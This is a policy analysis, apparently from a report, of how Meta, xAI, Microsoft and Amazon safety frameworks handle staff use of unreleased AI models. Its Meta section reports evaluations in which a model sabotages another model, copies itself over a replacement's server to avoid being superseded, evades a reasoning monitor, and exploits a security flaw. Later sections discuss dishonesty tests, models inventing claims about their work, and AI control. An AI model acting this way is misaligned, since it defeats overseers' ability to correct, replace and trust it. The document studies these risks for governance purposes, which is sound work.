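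Meta carries out a preliminary assessment before a controlled deployment if the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than models it has already released or tried on users. It has no such rule for internal deployment. A trial on 1% of Instagram users could therefore require a preliminary assessment, while giving every Meta employee access would not, although the general risk assessment and the cyber tests may still apply to employee access.

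The section on testing safeguards has a similar gap. Meta's two examples of adversaries are people with API access and people who can retrain an open-weight model. Neither example is an employee misusing an internal tool. The framework does mention insiders as people who might steal or tamper with the weights.

When Meta releases a model, the preparedness report is supposed to include evidence about risks from earlier deployments, and the framework specifically mentions internal ones. This is the main way outsiders could learn about staff use, but only after the fact. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that announced the framework, leaves out internal deployment. It says the standards apply to frontier deployments "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". A post for the general public is weak evidence of what the framework means,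 but it shows which deployments Meta chose to emphasise.

### Evidence from the Muse reports

Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first model under the new framework. The model is closed, unlike the open-weight Llama series that *Life After Llama* describes. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, has more than 150 pages, and its table of contents has no heading on internal deployment. Its overall risk finding concerns deployment in Meta AI, the company's assistant.

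Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological threats. The bar on deployment is ambiguous about whether staff could use the model in that state, and the report's governance section does not describe staff access. It does describe a controlled deployment to a small percentage of product users, who received early versions after preliminary assessments and with chemical and biological safeguards switched on. For future models, Meta promises to report relevant incidents, test results and monitoring findings from any pre-release deployment, "as applicable". Under the framework's definitions, that should include internal deployments.

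Meta ran the tests to decide whether to launch Muse Spark, but several are also relevant to internal use. To see whether the model could speed up AI research, Meta gave it difficult programming problems. It solved 42.9%, below the roughly 50% that Meta treats as a warning sign. In machine-learning competitions it won a medal in 15.8% of attempts, far below the 60% warning level. It also beat the best published human results on five of 20 research tasks, but not consistently. Meta concluded that the model could not yet accelerate AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it. These results suggest that automated research by Muse Spark posed little danger inside Meta in April 2026, but they come from test environments, not from observing staff at work.

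Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, ran experiments that look more like an internal deployment. In one, it told Muse Spark to sabotage another model by retraining it to behave maliciously, and Muse Spark completed several short tasks of this kind. In another, Muse Spark learned from company messages that a successor with different goals would replace it. When Apollo had strongly prompted it to achieve its assigned goal, it often copied itself onto the successor's server and replaced the successor. Meta did not base its risk rating directly on these results, because the scenarios were artificial and lacked realistic monitoring. That caution is reasonable, and Muse Spark's behaviour is harder to interpret because it showed more awareness of being tested than any model Apollo had previously observed.

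Meta's treatment of another test is less convincing for internal use. The Agentic Misalignment test measures how often a model takes harmful actions to pursue its goal or avoid replacement. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, just under the 50% limit that the framework gives as an example. Meta called this evaluation "forward-facing" because Muse Spark could not act as an autonomous agent in Meta AI. But that reason applies only to the product, and if employees ran the same model as an agent with tools, the result would apply to their work immediately.

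Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents to reason for longer. Meta found that this version stayed at the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, was an early chance to keep the promise about pre-release deployments. Its governance section mentions a controlled deployment to a small set of external users but no internal one, and the table of contents again has no heading on internal deployment. Meta centred the assessment on the programming interface, which it treated as an upper limit on the added risk across its "product surfaces". This is plausible for misuse by outsiders, who get tools and can write their own instructions for the model. It is less plausible for use by staff, because Meta has a version of the model without refusal training,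 which it uses in tests, and a model working inside the company might also have access to Meta's code and training systems.

Muse Spark 1.1 crossed one of the warning levels for automated research by solving 24 of 42 difficult programming problems at least once. After further tests, Meta still rated the loss-of-control risk moderate or lower, partly because the model could not reliably sustain research work. In a separate experiment, the model tried to complete a main task and a hidden one while an automated monitor read its reasoning, and it succeeded at both without detection in 6.8% of attempts. Meta assessed this ability "independent of the current state of Meta's deployment monitoring", so the result is weak evidence of how well the company would notice a model misbehaving while an employee was using it.

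Meta may have described internal risks in confidential summaries to the Californian authorities, so the lack of published findings does not mean that it has neglected those risks. But outsiders cannot tell from the main risk findings whether Meta has applied its new rules to its own staff.

In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability during a cybersecurity test. The testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given the model access to the internet, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective. Evaluation before release counts as development under the framework, so the test was probably not an internal deployment. The framework requires Meta to update a preparedness report promptly if a major incident materially changes its risk assessment, but there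 may be no report to update for a model that Meta has never released.

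## xAI's sentence on internal use, added in 2025 and missing in 2026

Between February 2025 and June 2026, xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, published five versions of its safety framework. Meta went from a few words on internal use in its first framework to a defined category in its second, but xAI was less consistent. It promised safeguards for internal deployment in two drafts, then omitted the promise from its first finished text. It added a sentence on internal use two days before California's TFAIA took effect, then left it out of the next version six months later.

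| Version | Internal use | Share of xAI's code written by its models | Numerical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts, 10 and 20 February 2025 | Safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment" | Plan to measure it | Example figures only |
| Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | No provision on deployment to staff | Same plan | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 dishonest answers on the MASK test |
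| Frontier AI Framework, 30 December 2025 | Review "before extensive rollout" | Same plan | Same two criteria |
| Frontier AI Framework, 30 June 2026 | No direct provision; "use" requires acceptable risk | No plan | None |

### The drafts of February 2025

xAI's first draft set different timing for precautions against malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI planned to build in safeguards before releasing Grok "for general availability" and to run its tests before "public deployment". For loss of control, it planned to have adequate safeguards in place "prior to broad internal or external deployment" and to check whether its loss-of-control tests suited both kinds of deployment. The different timing makes sense because loss of control, unlike misuse by outsiders, does not depend on release.

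Elsewhere in the draft, xAI considered safeguards adequate only if Grok's test results were within stated thresholds. Together, these passages would have stopped xAI from giving staff broad access to a model that failed its loss-of-control tests. The proposed tests covered honesty, whether the model valued gaining power, and whether it would resist changes to its values. None of xAI's later texts ties internal use to a test result in this way.

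But the drafts committed xAI to very little. The thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each. The framework applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and the promises on safeguards began with "we intend". xAI did not define "broad". Ten days later, xAI published a second draft that let Grok answer dangerous requests if the information was easy to find online, but the wording on internal deployment stayed the same.

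Both drafts also contained a plan to measure "internal AI usage". xAI would assess what percentage of its code or pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for review) Grok had generated, and might use other measures of how far AI had automated its research. A high percentage could be an early sign of the acceleration that other companies' AI R&D thresholds are meant to detect, although a model might write most of a company's routine code without improving its research much. xAI set no level at which it would act, and listed the measure among things it "may publish".

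### The August framework and its critics

xAI had planned to update the draft within three months and took six. The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August applied to its existing models as well as future ones. Both references to internal deployment had disappeared. xAI kept the sentence about checking its loss-of-control tests almost word for word but without the phrase "for both internal and external deployments". The omission was therefore not just a side effect of rewriting the whole section, although xAI gave no reason for it.

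Some provisions still applied to models that only staff use. xAI kept its plan to measure AI-written code and a passage on emergencies, which covers shutting down a system if letting it run would make a catastrophe materially more likely. That passage applies whether or not the system has been released. In the drafts, xAI said it "would" shut the system down, but from August it said only that it "may".

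To address loss of control, xAI relied heavily on public exposure. It pointed out that anyone could talk to Grok on X, Musk's social media platform, and comment on its answers, while xAI watched for signs of trouble. This may well help xAI find faults in a released model, but it can't help with a model that only employees can use.

AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, reviewed the framework within weeks in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It objected that xAI had not clarified whether "deployment" meant internal or external deployment, and called the plan to assess internal AI usage "better than nothing". It considered the removal of the evaluation thresholds the biggest change since the drafts, but did not point out that the drafts had mentioned internal deployment.

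The review also questioned xAI's claim that its security could prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch argued that such an attacker can compromise an employee, and Musk had recently said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. This matters for internal use because every employee with access to a model adds to the risk of theft. AI Lab Watch said that xAI had not replied to the criticism and that nobody else had disagreed with it.

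A second complaint came in the week that Governor Newsom signed the TFAIA, when The Information reported that xAI had violated its August policy almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation, and company documents supported the charge. Stein-Perlman accused xAI of breaking the policy quietly. He could catch this breach because xAI had released the model and published documents about it. Outsiders would have had much more trouble catching a breach of a promise about staff access.

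### Why the numerical criteria say little about staff use

The August framework introduced two criteria that a model must meet for "system deployment", and the December text repeated them. xAI never defined the term, so it is unclear whether either criterion applied before staff got access. Even if both did, they measure the wrong things for deciding whether staff should get access.

The first uses a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. It tests how well refusals and filters work against a user who wants a weapon. An engineer who asks Grok to repair a training script won't trigger those filters, and a model could refuse every question about pathogens and still damage the script.

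The version that staff use may also lack the filters. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which xAI published under its new name, SpaceXAI, reports a score of 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. The company ran the test without its standard safeguards to measure raw ability. It therefore evidently had a version without those safeguards in-house, and a refusal rate for the public system does not measure how that version behaves. The card does not state who could use it outside testing.

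The second criterion is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. AI Lab Watch quotes an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The answer counts as a lie if it differs from the model's answer to a neutral version of the question.

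MASK therefore measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a certain answer. It does not measure whether a model hides aims of its own from staff, which is the main worry about internal use. AI Lab Watch argued that such a model could behave honestly in tests so that the company would trust and deploy it. A good score would not distinguish it from a safe model.

The pass mark is also very low. MASK counts evasions and refusals separately from lies, so a model that lied 49% of the time and evaded every other question would pass without giving one honest answer. By AI Lab Watch's figures, the older Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and mostly evaded the rest. It would have failed, but it would have passed if it had lied in only 49%, even without answering honestly any more often.

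AI Lab Watch favoured two other approaches, AI control and auditing models for hidden aims. AI control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developer. Both approaches would suit internal use better than a single test before deployment, because staff keep giving models new tasks and permissions after the test.

A later SpaceXAI test, FalseClaimBench, comes closer to the problem. Described in the card for Grok 4.5, it checks whether a coding agent reports edits, fixes or commands that it never carried out. An employee who delegates work to an agent needs to know whether it does this. Grok 4.5 scored 84% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65%, where a higher score means fewer invented claims. SpaceXAI advertises accurate reporting as an ability, but no version of the framework sets a pass mark for it.

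### The sentence of December 2025

xAI renamed its policy the Frontier AI Framework in December. xAI (2025) stated that the new text complied with the TFAIA and quoted the Act's definition of catastrophic risk in full. In the section on deployment decisions, after a line about reviews before deployment, it added: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout."

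That sentence and the older plan to measure AI-written code are the only direct provisions on internal use in the December text. xAI probably added the new sentence more because of California's Act than because of AI Lab Watch's criticism. In thirteen words, it covers two of the Act's required topics, extensive internal use and evasion of oversight. xAI did not change the MASK criterion, which AI Lab Watch had criticized most.

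The phrase "extensive rollout" leaves open whether xAI would measure extent by the number of employees with access, the computing power the model uses, or how much the model may do without approval. A rollout can be small by one measure and extensive by another. If twelve researchers use a new model to run thousands of agents day and night on the company's training systems, the rollout is small by headcount but may be the most extensive in the company by the amount of unsupervised work. Evading oversight would also matter most in this case. A chatbot that helps three thousand office workers write emails would be extensive by headcount but much less dangerous.

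The sentence also leaves out who carries out the review, which tests it includes and what happens if the results are bad. xAI promised to review the risks before a rollout, but it did not promise to cancel the rollout or add safeguards. In that respect the December text is weaker than the February drafts, which called for adequate safeguards before broad internal deployment. It is stronger in that xAI wrote it in the present tense and applied it to current models.

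This may be enough for California, but probably not for New York, which will require a description "in detail" from January 2027.

The sentence is also evidence of what xAI means by "deployment". If reviews before deployment already covered staff access, xAI would probably not have needed a separate sentence on internal use with a later trigger. The December text therefore suggests that "deployment" normally means external deployment, and that the two numerical criteria did not apply to use by employees.

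xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows that the December framework was in use the following spring. In that card, dated 7 April, xAI assessed dangerous capabilities "in accordance with" its 2025 Frontier AI Framework.

### Does "use" in the June 2026 text cover staff?

The next text, which has the same title, took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) dropped the sentence on internal use, the plan to measure AI-written code and both numerical criteria. The June text refers to "risk tiers" for each category of risk but does not list them. xAI kept other parts of the December section on deployment decisions, such as limiting a model's full functionality to trusted parties, so it evidently reviewed that section and chose what to keep.

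The new text does include a broad condition that xAI will proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market "and/or the use of the model" only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This wording comes from the EU Code of Practice.

There is a good case that this covers use by employees. xAI lists use separately from development and from making the model available, so "use" should cover something the other two don't. Customers' use mostly follows from making the model available, so the natural addition is the company's own use. xAI also applies its risk management "throughout the entire model lifecycle", including to versions of a model that are still in training. On this reading, the June text improves on the December one, in which xAI promised only to review the risks of internal use. xAI would now have to refrain from that use if the risks were unacceptable.

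xAI's evaluations may come too late to cover internal use. The company performs them before a model's "wider deployment" and requires them before public release. "Wider" implies that a narrower deployment may come first, most obviously to staff. xAI could therefore let employees start using a model after only an informal judgement that the risk was acceptable, and finish the evaluations shortly before launch. If it never launched the model, the only deadline might be its promise of a full risk assessment at least once a year.

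The closest thing to a rule on staff use is that xAI may reassess a model with smaller evaluations if its "use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". This could equally describe giving a coding agent access to the company's training systems or adding Grok to a new feature on X. Either way, the evaluation is optional, and the wording suggests that it would come after the risk had risen.

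The word "use" therefore covers internal use again in principle, and a reader would be justified in holding xAI to it. But it does not replace the December sentence, which provided for a check on a named danger before a certain, vaguely defined point in internal use.

### Did the June text replace the December one?

xAI did not explain how the two documents relate, and the answer determines whether the sentence on internal use is still in force.

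Several facts suggest that the June document replaced the December one. They share a title and an abbreviation, and much of the June text repeats the December text. Nothing in the June text limits it to Europe. Shortly before the June document took effect, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page referred to "our Frontier AI Framework" in the singular, as if there were only one.

Other facts suggest that the 2026 text is a separate document for the EU. It takes much of its new vocabulary from European law, including "systemic risk" and "post-market monitoring", and cites the EU Code in its footnotes. It never names California's TFAIA, although the December text opened with a claim to comply with it. The omission was probably not careless, because SpaceX had named that Act among the regulatory risks facing xAI in May 2026, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial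 US S-1 filing* (2026). The 2026 text is also dated about a month before the European Commission's power to fine providers began.

California's requirement to justify material changes also suggests that the June text did not replace the earlier one. Removing the only sentence about reviewing internal use would surely be a material change, and the June text contains no justification, though xAI may have published one elsewhere.

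On balance, the EU reading explains more of the evidence, but the public documents do not confirm it. If it is right, the December text still applies in California, and the state's attorney general could penalise xAI for an extensive internal rollout without a review. If the June text replaced it everywhere, xAI's framework has only general language on a topic that the TFAIA requires it to cover. xAI would then need to cover the topic in another published document, as OpenAI has done.

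### Grok under SpaceX

*SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so the June framework dates from after the takeover. The company became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and by October its *Terms of Service* (2026) used the name SpaceXSI. The June text appears to be its latest framework, though the name changes would make a newer one easy to miss.

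The company has released at least three models since then. Park notes that Grok 4.5 came out on 9 July without a model card, which followed five days later. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes new safeguards in Grok 4.7 that block malicious requests about biology and hacking. These safeguards protect against outside users.

Meanwhile, the company's documents show that internal use has become more important. The SpaceXAI card for Grok 4.5 includes a test of how well the model can automate work on "new versions of itself". Its 29 tasks are ones that the company's engineers face, such as debugging the systems that train models, auditing training data, and working out when a model in training has learned to cheat for rewards. SpaceXAI presents the results as a selling point, under the heading "R&D Enablement". Another developer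 might use the same test to decide whether a model had crossed an AI R&D threshold, but xAI's framework has no such threshold.

A month later, the company had used Grok 4.5 to help train its successor, Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that Grok 4.5 models generated worked examples in science, software engineering and office work, and that automated checks removed faulty ones. This is an ordinary way to train a model today, and it gives one model influence over the next. Neither card's table of contents has a heading on the share of the company's code that its models write, the one measure of internal use that xAI had planned in every text from February to December 2025.

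## Microsoft's revised framework, which still does not mention internal use

xAI wrote a sentence on internal use and later left it out. Microsoft has never had one. Microsoft (2025) published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, and Microsoft (2026) revised it a year later. Neither version defines "deployment" or mentions the use of models by Microsoft's own staff. (OpenAI's document of the same name is unrelated.)

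The omission is harder to explain in the revised version. According to its change log, the update followed the completion of the EU Code of Practice, the RAISE Act and the TFAIA, all of which treat a developer's own use of a model separately from supply to others. Microsoft changed its list of risks, scope and timetable to fit the new rules but added nothing on internal use.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
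|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models tested | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those in scope of frontier AI laws, or substantially fine-tuned |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to "the deployed model's risk profile" |
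| Automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Used "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Reports on tracked risks to regulators | Not mentioned | "As required by regulation" |
| Internal use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Which models Microsoft tests, and when

Microsoft begins with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, a set of benchmarks for six general abilities. Two of these, software engineering and autonomous work with tools, are relevant to the work staff would give a model.

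In 2025, Microsoft ran these tests on any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, even if the model was meant only for employees. The 2026 version covers models that fall under the frontier AI laws. A very large internal model is still in scope, because California's Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whether or not the developer releases them. A smaller internal model might not be. One trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would be below that threshold, and it is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Microsoft still says in general terms that it assesses its "most advanced models", so it might test such a model anyway.

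The revision probably widened the framework's scope for released models, since the EU threshold is ten times lower. The framework also covers other companies' models, but only if Microsoft fine-tunes them with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It does not apply if Microsoft's researchers use an unmodified OpenAI model to automate their work.

Microsoft tests a model during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. It added the test after post-training in 2026. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable one, so this test comes at about the time when staff might start giving the model real work. But giving staff access does not itself trigger a test, and Microsoft does not promise to withhold the model from staff until it has the results.

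Microsoft also repeats the tests at least every six months to look for gains from fine-tuning and new tools. This applies to every model in scope, released or not, so it is the step that best covers internal use. But six months is long enough that staff could start using a new model and switch to the next one between two rounds of tests. Microsoft published its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 and announced a larger base model in October.

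### From deeper assessment to executive approval

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in these tests gets a deeper assessment. The 2025 version defined the phrase as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one ability, or better-than-frontier performance in most abilities. The 2026 version keeps the phrase but drops the definition. The old definition suited misuse by outsiders better than internal use, because a model that only matches a competitor's gives a criminal little new help but could still sabotage the code of the company that runs it.

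In the deeper assessment, Microsoft tries to bring out everything the model can do. Its evaluators may fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. These setups are closer to how engineers might use a model than the base model alone, which is all Meta tests for internal deployments. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each tracked risk, before counting any safeguards.

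Since 2026, Microsoft has promised to repeat this assessment only when the risks of the "deployed" model change materially. If "deployed" means released, the framework would not require a new assessment when Microsoft gives an in-house model access to the company's training systems, although the six-monthly benchmarks might lead to one.

Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium, but one rated high or critical first needs further review and safeguards that bring it down to low or medium. The security safeguards become stricter as the rating rises, though Microsoft also adjusts them to each model's abilities and how the model is made available. Nothing limits them to released models, so they should apply in some form to a model that only staff can use. At the high level, Microsoft restricts who can reach the weights of its most capable models, with exceptions for core researchers and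 the safety and security teams. Meta's 2025 framework similarly restricted access to a high-risk model to a core research team, but Microsoft's limit concerns the weights, so most of the workforce could still use the model through internal tools, as under Meta's 2026 framework.

The other safeguards are mostly for customers: refusals, documentation, abuse monitoring under Microsoft's Product Terms, and early release to trusted users. The 2025 version also mentioned automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This seems the most useful safeguard in either version against an agent that misbehaves inside the company, but the 2026 version omits it. Microsoft may still do this monitoring, and the 2026 version has more on responding to incidents.

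Finally, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to approve a recommendation for "secure and trustworthy deployment". The recommendation must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh it. Internal use needs this approval only if it counts as deployment.

### The autonomy scale

What counts as deployment matters most for advanced autonomy, Microsoft's equivalent of an AI R&D threshold. Both versions of the framework use the same scale.

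| Level | What the model can do | "Deployment requirements" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour | Allowed under the Responsible AI Program |
| Medium | Tasks worth a few hours of human work, with a person to correct complex errors | Allowed under the Responsible AI Program |
| High | A range of tasks worth several days of human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and mitigations |
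| Critical | "Fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding up AI research | Further review and mitigations |

A model at the critical level would be most valuable to AI developers such as Microsoft. But the framework makes the review a condition for deployment. If deployment means supplying the model to outsiders, Microsoft's researchers could have the model build its own successors before anyone carried out the review, and the review might never be required if Microsoft never sold the model.

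The column heading is probably an accident of layout. Microsoft uses the same columns for weapons and cyberattacks, where release is the main worry, and seems to have carried them over to autonomy without considering who would use such a model. Even if the gap was accidental, Microsoft left it in place when it revised the text. Amazon has a similar threshold.

The requirement to bring a model down to medium also suits autonomy poorly. Refusals can make a model useless to a bomb-maker while leaving it useful to everyone else. But a model rated medium for autonomy needs a person to help it recover from complex errors, so lowering a critical model's capability to that level would remove the autonomy that researchers wanted. Microsoft allows for safeguards in the surrounding system, so it could instead restrict the model's permissions and count that as mitigation. It does not say whether this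 would be enough.

The critical level is also hard to reach. A model that roughly doubled the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold, but Microsoft would rate its own such model high at most if people still ran part of the research. The high and critical levels have the same consequences, except that the critical level requires stronger security.

### The pause pledge and loss of control

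In both versions, Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Because the pledge includes development, it can apply to a model that has never left the company. But it may still allow engineers to use the existing model to write code while all further training is paused. The pledge would rule this out only if "deployment" includes internal use.

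Microsoft defines loss of control, one of the two risks added in 2026, as a model's ability to undermine human control so that, "when deployed", people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Taken literally, this excludes a model that escapes its researchers' control during an in-house experiment. The entry also sets no thresholds, and Microsoft is still working out how to test for loss of control before deployment and how much risk to accept. Until it has done so, its evaluators have no scale for rating a model on this risk, so they cannot trigger the safeguards that depend on a rating.

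In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft warns that AI agents can increase the risk of losing effective control and calls for guardrails and monitoring throughout a model's life, "including during pre-deployment testing". That broader scope would be a better basis for a definition than "when deployed". But Microsoft also says that the changes to its framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so the revision evidently did not change whatever the company did about internal use before February 2026.

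### The broader governance programme

Microsoft's broader AI governance programme applies to all the models it develops, including those too weak to fall under the framework. Its main policy is the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft recently rebuilt in two parts. The Developer Chapter covers Microsoft's own models, platforms and applications. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public.

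The Deployer Chapter has the kind of rules that the framework lacks. Before employees get an application, the responsible team must consider how they might misuse it, record the application in an internal registry and plan for incidents. Oversight arrangements include the ability to override or halt the system. Microsoft has described its rules for staff use of another company's chatbot in more detail than any rules it has for staff use of its own unreleased models.

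Microsoft does apply similar practices to its own finished products. Many of its engineers write code with GitHub Copilot, which the company assessed and tried with a few teams before rolling it out more widely. For sensitive code, Microsoft limits which models engineers may use, and people review or approve the AI's suggestions. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes MAI Code 2, one of the new models, as a direct contributor to GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's engineers may therefore increasingly write the company's code with its own models.

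In the transparency report, Microsoft calls its engineers' use of GitHub Copilot an "internal deployment", which is good evidence that the company ordinarily counts use by staff as deployment. Both versions of the framework refer to models "being developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", which hints that use and deployment are different things, but this is a passing description, and the terms in such lists often overlap. The transparency report is the stronger evidence for finished products. It is weaker evidence on whether "deployment" covers a research team's experiments with an unreleased model, since all of its examples of employee use involve finished applications.

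Most of the checks that Microsoft describes for unreleased models happen at launch. Microsoft explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary report to an international scheme, that teams usually red-team their own lower-risk models and that the company reviews the results in a "launch readiness assessment". A separate review of "Sensitive Uses" covers systems that could affect a person's life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. A model that automates AI research fits none of these descriptions well, although Microsoft also sent Copilot Cowork, an office agent, to this review because it can act on its own.

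The Standard has extra requirements for frontier models, but Microsoft says these lead teams to "the same expectations" as the framework, which has no rule on staff use of an unreleased frontier model.

Microsoft's account of MAI-Thinking-1 does not mention internal use either. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model, describes how developers first trained three specialists, for scientific reasoning, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into one model. Microsoft's account of the release starts with a private preview for selected customers, followed by a public preview in August 2026. It mentions safety tests before release, but not whether employees used the model or its specialists before customers did.

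### Does California's Act apply to Microsoft?

Microsoft easily passes the TFAIA's revenue test, but no Microsoft model is publicly known to meet the computing test. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not give a figure for training compute. The technical report contains enough information for an estimate, using the common rule of six operations per active parameter for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning:

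6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

This is about a fourteenth of the American threshold. Reinforcement learning would have had to use 13 times as much computing power as all the earlier training to make up the difference, but only a little over 40% as much to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it used less than that, the 2026 framework probably did not require Microsoft to test MAI-Thinking-1. The model card has no risk rating under the framework, which is consistent with this, though Microsoft might have published one elsewhere.

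Microsoft AI (2026) announced a newer and larger base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October, after completing its pre-training. 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage, gives its size as 80 billion active parameters. If Microsoft used as many tokens as for its predecessor, pre-training would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold but well below the American one. To reach 10^26 in pre-training, Microsoft would have needed about 208 trillion tokens, six times as many. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that the model took a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI had used for a comparable one, but outsiders cannot calculate the amount without OpenAI's figure. Suleyman also said that Microsoft had privately compared the two companies' models, so it was already testing MAI-Base-2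 internally.

The TFAIA requires Microsoft to publish a description of how it manages internal use, in its framework or elsewhere, only once it has started a training run above 10^26 operations. If it has not started one, the omission breaks no Californian rule. The 2026 transparency report covers Microsoft's compliance with AB 2013, California's law on training data, but mentions no separate document for the TFAIA. Microsoft's new promise to report on tracked risks "as required by regulation" would commit it to sending the state confidential summaries about internal use, but would not meet the requirement for a public description.

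## Amazon's safeguards, tied to public deployment

Amazon, like Microsoft, does not define "deployment". But it adds the word "publicly" in two sentences of its framework, which may exclude use by its own staff from the main safety rule.

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, in line with the Seoul commitments. It sets one threshold each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon first runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the most a model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check that its protections work. Amazon requires safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold, but it is inconsistent about when they must be in place.

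| Part of the framework | Promise about a model past a threshold | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Amazon will not "deploy" it without safeguards | Deployment |
| Overview | It "will not be publicly deployed" without safeguards | Public deployment |
| Thresholds | The development team will apply safeguards | Test result |
| Evaluations | Amazon will not "deploy" it until safeguards are in place | Deployment |
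| Safeguards | Amazon will add safeguards "upon determining" that the model is past the threshold, and will not "deploy" it if they fall short | Test result, then deployment |
| Governance | Models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied" | Public release |

### Does "publicly" define "deploy"?

Amazon plausibly means public deployment throughout. The overview summarises the later sections, so its "publicly deployed" looks like a paraphrase of "deploy" in the section on evaluations. A single bullet point in the governance section requires evaluations before "deployment", has Amazon review the results during "launch processes", and forbids public release without safeguards, as if deployment, launch and public release were the same event. Amazon also describes its thresholds as abilities that could seriously harm the public "if misused".

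On the other hand, if "deploy" already meant public deployment, Amazon didn't need the adverb. It may have made a promise about deployment in general and then twice mentioned public deployment as the most important case. The document's security appendix also uses the word in the ordinary engineering sense of putting software into operation, describing a "pipeline deployment tool" for installing updates and reversing them.

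Amazon's October 2025 report to the G7's Hiroshima process leaves unclear whether Amazon counts its own use of AI as deployment. Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" and says two sentences later that it "builds and uses" AI across many of its businesses. If "deployer" corresponds to "uses", deploying includes using. But the sentence in between is about selling AI services through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, and "deployer" could just as well refer to that.

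The best evidence is how Amazon's own safety team has applied the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as requiring a risk assessment of "every release" before deployment. The team treats release and deployment as one step, so the narrow reading probably describes Amazon's practice, although the framework does not state it as a definition. That reading may exclude private previews for a few chosen customers as well as use by staff, since such previews are arguably not public either.

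The promises triggered by a test result do not depend on this question. Amazon tests models during training as well as before deployment, so it could find that a model has crossed a threshold while only staff can use it. The evaluation team must then report the result to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, so Amazon's leaders should know about a dangerous model before launch. But Amazon's only deadline for the safeguards is deployment, and it designs its safety measures to stop people from drawing out the dangerous ability "following deployment". Only the security measures, which protect the model's weights, clearly make sense from the day of the test result.

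### A research threshold with a launch deadline

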